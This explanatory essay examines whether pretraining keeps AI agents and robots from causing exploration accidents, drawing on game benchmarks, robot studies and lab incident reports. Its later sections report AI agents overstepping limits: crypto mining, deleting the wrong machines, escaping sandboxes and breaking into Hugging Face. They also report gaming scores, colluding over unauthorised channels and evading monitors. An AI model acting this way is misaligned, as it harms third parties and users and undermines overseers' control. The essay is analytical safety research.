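Success could make a wrong belief harder to correct. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of another game in 37 moves while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. It kept this belief in the second level and never recovered. Similarly, an agent that runs a dangerous command once without causing harm might conclude that the command is safe.

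### From 0.5% to 100%

Scores rose extremely fast over the following months:

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard setup | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
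| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Results* gives the highest scores from July onward, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the standard scores for the last three models, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The three models' higher scores come from a setup that also preserves their hidden reasoning between moves. Whether to preserve this reasoning had already been disputed in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* attributes Sol's 7.8% to the official software discarding its reasoning after every action. Some of the early failures therefore probably occurred because models lost what they had learned from exploring.

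GPT-6 Astra also needed little trial and error. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It wrote down the game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking objects and planning moves. ARC Prize's expectation that AI would need much more exploration than people, even when it could solve a game, turned out to be wrong for the best models.

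We can't be sure how unfamiliar the games still were. The foundation warned at launch that developers could raise scores by training models on large numbers of similar games, without making them better at anything else. It tests models on unpublished games, which prevents them from memorizing answers but not from learning the general style. Part of the original difficulty may also have come from the pictures. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five text games, made separately from its main benchmark, that imitate the logic of ARC-AGI-3 games as closely as possible. On these, people no longer needed fewer steps than models.

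A high score is also weak evidence of caution, because mistakes in these games have minor consequences. Many games have an undo button, and a lost attempt restarts only the current level, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026). An agent can walk into a hazard to see what happens and lose only a few actions. The foundation argues that using fewer actions reduces exposure to hazards. This is true if the average action does not become more dangerous, but an agent trying to learn in few actions might choose the riskiest experiments because they reveal the most.

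### Games that end at the first fatal mistake

NetHack is nearly the opposite of ARC-AGI-3. It is a classic game about exploring a dungeon, and players have written extensively about its rules and dangers. But death ends the game permanently, and a game can last more than 10,000 actions. If every action carried the same risk $p$, a player would have an even chance of surviving 10,000 of them only if

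$$(1-p)^{10000} \ge 0.5,$$

which requires $p$ to be below about 1 in 14,400. An agent can play sensibly nearly all the time and still die early.

*BALROG* (2024), a collection of games for testing language models, includes NetHack. It scores each NetHack run by how often human players who got equally far went on to win. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *PRO-LONG* that the best published run on BALROG's NetHack leaderboard scored 20.6%. That run was the best of five attempts by GPT-6 Astra, which scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. The model did far better on ARC-AGI-3, where it had to discover the games' rules, than on NetHack, whose rules are published.

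The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the official NetHack agent sees only its last 16 observations and has no tools, and the dungeon is partly random. ARC-AGI-3 games are shorter and always respond to the same actions in the same way. Still, the result suggests that written knowledge of dangers isn't enough to keep an agent alive through a long game where it can't undo its actions.

Fox and colleagues gave agents five lives in a row in the same dungeon. Some agents had a complete, searchable log of everything they had seen and done in earlier lives. With GPT-5.6, the best score over five lives averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. In the first life, with no earlier experience to consult, the log made only a modest difference. The agents improved by using records of their own deaths, and learning from failures that serious would do real harm outside a game.

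The agents could also submit up to 30 moves at once. An agent that submitted a full batch chose the last move without seeing the results of the previous 29, while a person can look at the screen after every key press. It is unclear how many deaths this caused, but very little human advice about NetHack would have been written for someone playing this way.

Singh and colleagues tested whether agents could apply what they had learned to dungeons they hadn't seen. Each model played ten new games per round and revised its notes and tools between rounds, 40 times in total. Claude Opus 5.5 raised its average game score from about 2,000 to about 6,000. The other five models showed no reliable improvement, and GPT-5.6 Sol's average fell from about 570 to 420.

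In an early NetHack game, Opus 5.5 died while praying through raw keystrokes, although it had a safer method in its own control program. Prayer can rescue a dying character, but only under certain conditions. Opus 5.5 then added a rule that it should pray only through the program. In a later game, a prayer made this way healed it, and it went on to score 25,822, compared with 576 in the earlier game. We can't infer from one death how these models usually die, but this one looks more like a mistake with a known hazard than an encounter with an unfamiliar one.

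### Missing knowledge and misused knowledge

The ARC Prize Foundation originally attributed the low scores mainly to missing knowledge. It argued that reasoning models do well only in domains that their training covers and that provide exact feedback. If so, accidents should happen mostly where human data is scarce, and more data should prevent them.

Other results fit this explanation poorly. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with software that managed its memory and tools, although its weights and training data were the same. In a different game, it scored 0% both ways. Fox and colleagues found a similar effect across all 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. GPT-5.5 scored 24.0% as an ordinary coding agent and 41.2% when it could also search a full log of its own actions, which contained nothing it hadn't already observed.

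Singh and colleagues looked at the question more directly by sorting chess mistakes according to what the agent had saved from earlier games. GPT-5.6 Luna ignored its relevant notes and tools in about 98% of decisions, while four stronger models ignored theirs in only 2–6%. But 83–99% of the mistakes these four made happened while they were using a saved tool or note that covered the problem. Either the saved advice was poor or the agent applied it badly, and the results don't show which. Another language model did much of the sorting, so the exact percentages may be somewhat inaccurate.

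Both explanations seem right for different accidents. An agent has to experiment because it lacks knowledge, and its experiments go wrong when it misapplies what it does know. More human data should fill gaps in knowledge, but it could also make misapplication worse, because a model that knows more games has more ways to mistake a new game for a familiar one. However, the recent ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest that the best models now correct such mistakes quickly, at least when a mistake does no lasting damage.

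### Reading, asking and practising on a copy

An agent can avoid a danger it didn't already know about by finding out before it acts. It could read the manual, ask someone or try the action on a copy.

Agents sometimes inspect their environment before acting, even when they don't need to. In the chess experiment, GPT-5.5 kept starting its games by listing and reading files, although its notes included an instruction to load a saved program immediately. This wasted steps in chess but would be useful on an unfamiliar computer. The evidence on asking for approval is less encouraging. In OpenAI's simulated office, GPT-5.6 Sol often went ahead without approval unless there were written instructions to ask for it.

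The best evidence is for practising on a copy of the environment. Fox and colleagues didn't tell their agents to build simulators, but GPT-5.5 wrote one for a game about moving two blocks through a maze. It used the simulator to search for routes of more than 50 moves before making them, and scored 100% in all five runs. Without the log, it averaged 34.2%. ARC Prize saw GPT-6 Astra do the same with Fox and colleagues' software. In a maze with guards, Astra wrote a navigation program, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize saw no sign that Astra tried to break out of its sandbox.

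Developers can also require this. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) made models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against past observations and plan by simulating moves in it. The system scored about 99% on the public games, using Claude Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 for games on which Opus did poorly.

A simulator that an agent writes from experience contains only what the agent has already seen or guessed. In the two-block maze, GPT-5.5 had to add switches to its program when later levels introduced them. If the first switch had been a deadly trap, the simulator would not have predicted it. Software agents can often do better by copying the real program. The dental practice's agent could install the appointment program on a spare machine, delete the temporary file there and see the bookings disappear. Building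 a simulator helped the agent win the games, but copying an office program takes time and may bring no reward if the file turns out to be harmless. An agent trained mainly to finish tasks therefore has less reason to do it.

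## Robot studies and the shortage of data on bodies

A software agent can often practise on a copy of a program, but a robot has no exact copy of a kitchen to practise in, and it can't undo breaking a plate. Amodei and colleagues suggested in 2016 that a learner could start from recordings of experts doing the task, and robot training is the closest case to this proposal. A person steers the robot by remote control while software records its movements, and the robot then learns to imitate the recordings.

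Robots are the hardest case for premise 1, that human data contains plenty of guidance on sensible action. People have written a great deal about broken glass and hot oil, and have filmed themselves handling both. But text and video don't record how hard a hand squeezed or what the fingertips felt, or include the commands that would make a particular robot arm do the same. *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that human movement doesn't map directly onto a robot's joints. For example, a robot with a two-fingered gripper can't copy someone who steadies a slipping jar with their little finger.

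### How a vision-language-action model works

Developers try to fill this gap with *vision-language-action models*, robot controllers that are built on a model pretrained on images and text, then trained on robot data. The paper $\pi^*_{0.6}$ (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the company Physical Intelligence. The company started with Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion parameters, and added a smaller network that produces movements. It trained the system on web data and on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations with many different robots.

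To make coffee, the robot repeats these steps:

1. The model receives images from three cameras, the positions of the robot's joints and grippers, and an instruction such as "make me an espresso".
2. It writes down the next subtask, such as picking up the cup.
3. The movement network starts from random numbers and refines them into a short series of joint positions and gripper commands.
4. The robot carries out these commands at a rate of 50 per second.

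Human text and pictures probably help most with choosing the subtask, because they let the model recognise a cup and infer that it belongs under the spout. Movement depends mainly on robot demonstrations, which are far scarcer than text, and small errors in movement can do damage. A ten-minute task takes 30,000 commands, so if one command in a million broke something, the robot would break something in about 3% of tasks, even if its errors never compounded.

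### Learning from people and from other robots

Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested how much one of Physical Intelligence's models could learn from watching people. The people wore cameras on their heads and wrists, and the team recorded three to five hours of each task. Software reconstructed the positions of their hands, and the model learned to predict how the hands would move, just as it predicts the movements of a robot's arms. Half of the training data came from people and half from robots doing the most similar task. The robot then had to do something that only the people had shown:

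| Task | Trained on robot data only | With human recordings added |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack in a new home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser in a new home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing new kinds of objects from a table | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs by colour | 57% | 78% |

The figures for tidying are success rates, and the others measure how many objects the robot placed correctly.

The robot learned from the recordings which carton each egg belonged in, but not how to hold an egg. It is hard to estimate from video how far a person's hand has opened around an object, so Kareer and colleagues left gripper commands out of the human data. The robot learned to grip entirely from robot demonstrations.

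Human recordings also helped only if the model had already trained on varied robot data. Models with only image and text pretraining, or with a quarter of the usual variety of robot data, gained nothing from them. On the dresser task, the recordings may have made models with less varied pretraining worse. Clear gains appeared at three quarters of the usual variety and grew when pretraining included other types of robot. Premise 2 requires turning human behaviour into robot behaviour, and for these tasks a prior from images and text wasn't enough to do that.

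Skills also transfer imperfectly from one robot to another. Kareer and colleagues collected 400 demonstrations of table clearing on one type of arm and tested the model on a different type. The demonstrations helped, as the human recordings had, but neither worked as well as demonstrations on the tested arm. However, Parada (2026) reports in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that Google DeepMind's smallest new robot model can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot within a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. The announcement gives no success rates or breakage counts for the new bodies, so we can't tell how safely the adapted robots operate.

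### Recognising danger

A robot may have an accident because it doesn't recognise a danger, or because it recognises the danger but can't move safely around it. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV tests measure recognition, which roboticists call semantic safety. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues based 319 written scenes on injury reports from American hospitals in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025). In one, a three-year-old has a pill in his mouth from his grandmother's pill case. The model has to choose the most likely injury from four options, judge its severity, and predict how a proposed action would change the risk.

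GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, then among the best models, identified the injury 92.3% of the time on average. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) had already found scores of about 90% for older models on the first version of the test. Pretraining evidently teaches models a lot about which everyday situations are dangerous.

Scores were lower on questions closer to what a robot has to do. The best models were right 74% of the time about whether an action would make things safer or more dangerous. When models had to recognise risks in short videos instead of text, accuracy fell by 27 percentage points for Claude and 40 for GPT-5. Gemini did better with video, but its estimate of the last moment when someone could have prevented the injury was within half a second of the human answer in only 56% of cases.

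Models did worst when they had to respect the limits of a robot's body. For example, a model might be told that a robot can lift 10 kilograms with one arm and 20 with both, and then have to point out the objects in a picture that the robot could safely lift. Models broke the stated limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. The best models' most common errors involved the shape and type of the gripper. Models were given the rules but had to judge from a picture whether an object was too heavy or would twist out of a simple clamp. Human writing contains little about clamps like this because people pick things up with their hands.

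These models are now more than a year old, and *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports large improvements in following safety instructions and detecting people. The new model plans a robot's work, and a vision-language-action model carries out the movements. It stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and resumed work once the area was clear. But it was off by an average of 0.96 seconds in finding the critical moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. Stopping that late would spill nearly 50 millilitres if the coffee were pouring at 50 millilitres per second.

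### Moving without causing damage

To measure damage directly, researchers mostly use simulators. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, placed a robot in simulated homes and counted two kinds of harm. The robot cost covers risks to the robot itself, such as collisions with fixed parts of the house. The object cost rises by 1 whenever the robot moves or turns an unrelated object too far, and by 2 if it disturbs several at once. These are the average costs per attempt when the robot had to find an object in the house:

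| Training | Success rate | Robot cost | Object cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from scratch | 80% | 6.6 | 2.6 |
| Imitation of experts only (three versions) | 38–58% | 13.2–17.3 | 0.2–0.3 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 82% | 12.0 | 0.3 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with a harm limit | 87% | 1.7 | 0.2 |

Robots that started from expert demonstrations did about an eighth as much harm to objects as robots that learned from scratch, but nearly twice as much harm to themselves. The total of the two harms was higher for the robots that started from demonstrations. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the robots that learned from scratch used a different method, and the table covers finished policies, not accidents during training. Still, it is one of the few direct comparisons of harm with and without demonstrations, and it only partly supports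 the argument that pretraining makes exploration accidents a minor problem.

Adding a limit on harm made a much bigger difference. If $J_r$ is the average reward, $J_c$ the average harm and $b$ the limit, training tries to maximise

$$J_r - \lambda\,(J_c - b).$$

The weight $\lambda$ rises while harm is above the limit and falls when harm drops below it, so the penalty for each collision grows until the robot has few enough of them. A fixed penalty worked less well, with a success rate of 75% and a robot cost of 4.4. The robot needs examples of harm to learn from the limit, so Zhang and colleagues deliberately provoke many kinds of unsafe behaviour in the simulator. *ShieldVLA* (2026) presents a later method that separates pursuing reward from recovering near unsafe states. This method cut harm by 57% on average relative to SafeVLA.

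Robots that complete a task often do damage along the way. *OopsieVerse* (2026) gives every object in a simulator a health score from 0 to 100, which drops when the robot hits, crushes, overheats or wets the object too much. These are results for GR00T, a vision-language-action model from Nvidia, without extra training for the tasks:

| Task | Completed | Completed without damage |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a microwave door | 92% | 4% |
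| Turning on a microwave | 92% | 12% |
| Turning on a stove | 88% | 8% |
| Opening a single door | 92% | 32% |
| Moving an item from the counter to the microwave | 20% | 20% |

The exact rates depend on damage thresholds set by hand. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) based its thresholds on safety standards and hardware limits where possible, and found smaller but still substantial gaps. Fifteen models succeeded at more than 90% of simulated tabletop tasks, yet broke a safety rule in 18–28% of attempts. In kitchen tasks, 38–56% of successful attempts broke at least one rule. Some violations are minor, since pushing a nearby object more than 5 millimetres counts as one.

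Careless demonstrations are partly to blame. For *OopsieVerse*, people steered a simulated robot using a video feed, and some also saw a display of each object's health. A policy that learned to wipe a countertop from all the recordings succeeded every time, but it avoided significant damage in only 35% of its attempts. Policies trained only on recordings made with the health display, or on recordings with the damaging parts removed, were substantially safer. Expert demonstrations can therefore teach a robot to do harm that the experts didn't notice.

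A small test on a real robot arm showed the same difference. The arm had to put a cereal box on a shelf near fragile objects and pour water near a laptop. A policy trained on recordings without the health display behaved unsafely in 15 of 20 attempts. A policy trained after damaging recordings were removed did so in 3 of 20, and completed the tasks about as often. Both policies learned from human demonstrations, so the quality of the demonstrations mattered a great deal.

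### Practising on real robots

Even with good demonstrations, a robot usually needs practice to become fast and reliable. In human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, a person watches the robot practise and takes over when it goes wrong. An earlier system called HIL-SERL trained real robots on individual tasks this way, using demonstrations, corrections and the robot's own attempts. Amin and colleagues applied the same combination to a large vision-language-action model, which they call $\pi^*_{0.6}$. Their method works like this:

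1. The pretrained model learns a specific task from demonstrations.
2. Robots attempt the task. In some attempts, an expert takes over by remote control to prevent or correct a mistake.
3. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure.
4. A second network learns to forecast how many steps remain until success. It forecasts a very poor result if the attempt seems likely to fail.
5. The team uses these forecasts to label each action as good or bad, then trains the robot on all the data, labels included. Afterwards, the robot runs with the label set to good.

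The label depends on the action's *advantage*. If $V_t$ is the forecast at step $t$, written as minus the number of steps remaining, the advantage over the next $N$ steps is

$$A = -N + V_{t+N} - V_t.$$

Suppose a robot is forecast to need 100 more steps to fold a shirt. If the forecast is 80 after the next 10 steps, the advantage is $-10 - 80 + 100 = 10$, because the robot has saved 10 steps. If the forecast is 95, the advantage is −5. An action counts as good if its advantage is above a threshold for that task, and human corrections always count as good.

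Each round of training starts again from the pretrained model, because Amin and colleagues found that this helps prevent the policy from drifting over several rounds. This is a practical version of premise 4, that training should move the policy only a small distance. But it doesn't set a fixed limit on that distance, and the robot still learns from all the data collected so far.

The robots practised on a fairly large scale. For assembling cardboard boxes, each of two rounds included 600 attempts without human help and 360 with human corrections. For folding T-shirts and shorts, each round had 300 attempts without corrections, spread over four robots. Practice more than doubled the number of espressos and varied laundry items the robots finished per hour, and roughly halved their failures on these tasks. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except varied laundry. One robot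 made espresso for 13 hours straight.

In another experiment, the robot often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, without corrections or extra demonstrations, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. Practice can therefore remove a specific mistake that remains after training on demonstrations.

We know much less about damage. The main results cover success and speed but don't separately count collisions, spills or broken equipment. Dropping the coffee machine's filter holder or spilling the coffee counted as a failed attempt, so the success rate partly reflects accidents. But many failures were harmless, and most of those on the box task happened because the robot ran out of time. The 360 attempts with corrections don't give an accident rate either, because experts also stepped in to help with steps the robot couldn't work out by itself.

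### What kept the practice safe

Amin and colleagues describe their robots' exploration as "largely greedy". The robots try new things only through the randomness in their policy and through human corrections. The researchers consider this "reasonable when the initial imitation learning policy already takes reasonable actions", which is close to the argument from pretraining. The folding results support this view. The robot already folded most T-shirts and shorts before it began to practise, so most of its attempts were sensible, as we would expect from premise 3.

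But the prior was only one of several protections. Experts could take over in some attempts, people reset the scene after each one, and the arms were fixed in place. The robots also handled shirts, cardboard and coffee. If the finished robot failed at 10% of 960 attempts with cardboard boxes, the 96 failures would do very little damage. If it were stacking wine glasses and half of those failures broke one, it would break 48 glasses.

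Nobody seems to have repeated this kind of practice on real robots with the same prior and fewer safeguards, so we can't tell exactly how much each contributed. Simulations come closer to that comparison. *SafeLoop* (2026) adds a safety layer to an existing vision-language-action model. With one model, this cut the rate of hazards involving the robot's body from 22.9% to 5.7% of attempts, with similar task success. The model and its prior were unchanged, so the safety layer accounts for the whole improvement. Stopping the robot when it seemed to be in trouble also kept body hazards low, but it left more hazards to objects, at 10.7% of attempts compared with 6.8%, since a robot that freezes while holding a full cup at an angle, for example, may still spill it.

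Wendl and colleagues' race car, one of the few real machines for which harm was recorded throughout training, had a safeguard as well as a cautious prior. Developers don't rely on the prior alone either. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a model that reasons about safety and separate low-level systems for avoiding collisions. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that the ability of the company's models to stop for people "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

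The prior is probably the main reason practice on real robots was productive. But the safeguards and cheap objects probably did more than the prior to keep mistakes from being expensive, since even well-trained models often do damage in simulators while completing their tasks.

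## Reports from inside the laboratories

Physical Intelligence's robots practised on shirts and cardboard, so their mistakes did little damage. Sandboxes give language model developers similar protection, but only as long as the models stay inside them. Developers also use new models for their own research before release, often with access to real files and servers. Several developers have published accounts of what went wrong.

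### Mining cryptocurrency during training

*Let It Flow* (2025), by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, describes how the team built ROME, an agent for programming and other computer work. During training, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the team's servers. Some of it came from attempts to reach internal systems, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an outside attacker or a faulty setting, but the alerts recurred across several training runs and coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code.

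The agent used the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency, which took computing power away from training and raised the cost. It also opened a connection that someone outside could have used to control a server. Neither action was part of its tasks or needed to complete them.

Before reinforcement learning, ROME had much more than a general pretrained prior. The team trained a pretrained model on about 500 billion more tokens of mostly programming data, then on about 300 billion tokens of agents at work, generated by stronger models, and then fine-tuned it on further examples. This is close to the remedy proposed in 2016, but it didn't prevent the accidents. Rare behaviour can still turn up often in a large training run.

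Mining takes too many correct steps to be a random blunder. Purposeful overreach is the closest of the five kinds, but the mining didn't help finish the task, so its purpose is unclear. The team attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, but in its account of the episodes it doesn't compare ROME with the same model before that stage, so the behaviour may have come from earlier training.

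The team responded with more demonstrations. It built tasks containing hidden security traps and created examples of an agent completing them safely.

### Two requests to stop or delete something

In one case from OpenAI's internal use, a user gave GPT-5.6 Sol permission to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software), numbered 1, 2 and 3 in OpenAI's summary. Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, without asking. It shut down programs running on those machines and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost, and it stopped when the user objected. OpenAI's automated monitor also detected the episode.

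OpenAI attributes such behaviour to eagerness to finish and a permissive reading of instructions, in which the model assumes it may do anything that nobody has clearly forbidden. Sol may have misread the situation, thinking the user had got the names wrong, or it may have purposefully overreached, knowing these might be the wrong machines but going ahead to get the job done. In either case, asking the user first would have prevented the damage.

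Anthropic describes a similar accident in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A researcher asked an earlier version of the model to stop one evaluation that no longer produced useful results. The model stopped all similar evaluations, including every other user's, despite specific warnings to be careful about this. The evaluations were costly to run.

The warnings make this look like a known-hazard mistake, the kind pretraining is supposed to help with most. Because of them, the model didn't even have to remember the danger from its training. It might instead have misjudged how much its command would stop, which would make this a misread situation.

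Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all involving earlier versions of the model. Before allowing the model to be used internally as an agent, the company had spent 24 hours running about a dozen sets of safety checks. The checks missed the most worrying behaviour, partly because long working sessions are hard to simulate.

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far but also thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients on more dangerous climbs. For example, suppose a new model has half as many accidents per task as the old one, but people give it five times as many tasks and each accident does three times as much damage. Total harm then rises by a factor of

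$$0.5 \times 5 \times 3 = 7.5.$$

The argument from pretraining is only that harmful trials are rare, which could be true of a model like this even if total harm increased.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of problems called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. Agents running mainly on an unreleased research model, with some on GPT-5.6 Sol, escaped their sandbox and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, the agents obtained credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories. Their behavior was mostly purposeful overreach rather than an exploration accident. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI began investigating on July 19 after one of its security alerts, and connected its agents to the intrusion the next day.

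OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four patterns in the agents' behaviour. They cheated to raise their scores, rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted goals from one another. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on an improvised message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

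Training may have reinforced some of these habits. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, but the software gave it no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment widely, took control of the machine, changed the time and earned a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. It also found that agents increasingly shared data through channels they weren't supposed to use.

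This is evidence against premise 4, that training moves the policy only a small distance. A pretrained prior should also protect least in this situation, because the harmful attempts scored higher than the harmless ones. OpenAI says only that the reinforcement may have contributed, and it hasn't shown that the same model would have behaved well without it.

To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had also run the agents without the filters, cautious instructions and automatic reviews that accompany its products. The monitors that read models' reasoning weren't running either, and OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. In later experiments, the instructions and software from its products reduced the models' tendency to attack outside systems, in the best case by a factor of more than 100. The incident is therefore a poor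 guide to how often customers' agents do such things, but it shows that what the models had learned from human data wasn't enough to restrain them without these safeguards.

Several agents refused to take part, and one wrote that it shouldn't harm real systems without authorization. When another agent posted "GO", the first took this as authorization and continued.

The agents had also misunderstood the test. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that outside investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, saw a different motive from the one in most press accounts. The agents could already produce the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, in case it could detect their cheating. OpenAI's scorer didn't run the check they were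 guarding against, so the attack gained them nothing.

The agents were acting to learn, so the attack was exploration in the first sense. It also rested on a false belief about local facts, as in a misread situation. But some agents recognized that their actions were probably unauthorized, so ignorance explains only part of the attack.

### Fewer random trials, more coherent ones

None of these cases looks like random choice, which supports premise 3, that the agent's trials come from its policy and not from random actions. Even the crudest actions usually had an understandable purpose. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal agent whose commands kept hanging. It tried to kill every process it had permission to kill, but the command timed out. In another case, the model noticed that a resource was missing and began exploring other machines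 without a good reason, including some belonging to other employees, which it failed to get into. Of these cases, this one is the closest to aimless exploration.

These reports can't prove that random blunders have disappeared, because the developers were mostly looking for deliberate misbehaviour. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, but only ones in which an agent clearly acted against the user's intentions, so a mistyped folder name wouldn't qualify. A better reason to think random blunders are rare is that agents can finish long tasks, which they couldn't do if they blundered often.

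The same cases also support the 2016 paper's concern that coherent exploration could be worse than random actions. Random actions almost never complete a long series of correct steps, but an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete a five-step break-in in 59% of attempts. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and the same number of random actions would probably have achieved nothing.

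Persistence has a similar effect. OpenAI told its long-running internal model to post the results of a machine learning experiment only on Slack. But the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on called for posting them on GitHub, and the model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to do so. Earlier models had given up at this point, so their lack of persistence had worked as a safeguard.

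Competent agents can also act on a false belief for a long time. Anthropic investigated several cybersecurity incidents involving its models and found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. In the most concerning case, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Training in sandboxes may contribute to this problem, because an agent that has mostly worked in simulations has some reason to expect that it is in another one.

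Both readings seem right, because pretraining makes an agent better at carrying out both good and bad plans. But harm from coherent plans matters more in judging whether accidents are a minor problem, because an agent blundering at random was never likely to break into another company.

### What selective disclosure hides

Companies choose which incidents to publish, so the published cases can't show how common accidents are or which developer has the most. Of the 44 cases in METR's catalogue, 18 came from its own evaluations, two came anonymously from companies, and 24 came from public documents (21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post). None of the public cases came from Google or Meta, although both took part in the assessment for which METR compiled the catalogue, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic's share may be large only because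 it publishes more.

Companies also can't report what they don't notice or understand. An OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May. In late June, staff responding to a security alert linked unusual activity to an ExploitGym test but decided they didn't need to stop it. In early July, the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't grasp the significance of the message board. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves, and Interconnects AI thinks more undiscovered or unreported cases are likely.

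Outside investigations help, but they also have limits. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, covered events from June 26 to July 13 and spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices. They state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But Forlini points out that OpenAI's public report omits the exact prompt it gave the agents. Changing the instructions and surrounding software can change the models' behaviour a hundredfold, so without the prompt it is hard to tell how much of the incident came from the model and how much from its instructions.

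Rates from internal monitoring are more informative than individual stories, but they include only what the monitors catch. For the later Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that monitoring caught the model working around safety restrictions, or launching other agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. If the monitors caught only one case in ten, the true rate could be as high as 0.1%. Monitoring designed to catch deliberate overreach may also miss an agent that deletes the wrong file by mistake.

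## Accidents with agents in use

Customers run agents on their own computers and servers, often with the same access they have themselves. When something goes wrong, many post the details online, sometimes including the exact command that did the damage. Readers can often infer from the command what the agent believed. But each post is one person's account, and outsiders have seldom checked the records behind it.

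### A home folder mistaken for a temporary one

*Incident 1671* in the AI Incident Database describes how Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, lost most of the files on a Mac the day after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. Shumer had given a clean-up task to Codex in its Ultra mode, which lets the agent do a great deal by itself. A second agent, which was there to review the work, ran `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`. This command deletes Shumer's home folder, where a Mac keeps a user's documents and settings, without asking for confirmation. Shumer stopped the process too late to save most of the files.

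OpenAI investigated a handful of similar reports and found a common cause. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, explained it in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces. The variable `$HOME` stores the location of the user's home folder. The agent tried to point `$HOME` to a temporary folder to work in, and later deleted the real home folder by mistake.

Sottiaux's post doesn't explain how the two got confused, but it could easily happen. Suppose an agent sets `$HOME` to `/tmp/test` in one terminal session and runs its tests there. If it then cleans up in a new session, `$HOME` has its usual value again, and the command meant to delete the test folder deletes the user's files instead.

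This was a misread situation, because the deletion would have been fine if the variable had pointed where the agent thought it did. The agent could have checked in a fraction of a second by printing the variable's value first. The accident was also partly a known-hazard mistake, since programmers have warned each other for decades about deletion commands that contain variables.

The deletions mostly happened when users had given Codex full access to their computers, with no sandbox and no automatic review. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) found that every deletion reported by then had happened in full-access mode. Agents in a sandbox may have made the same mistake and had the command fail, so this doesn't show that they were better informed.

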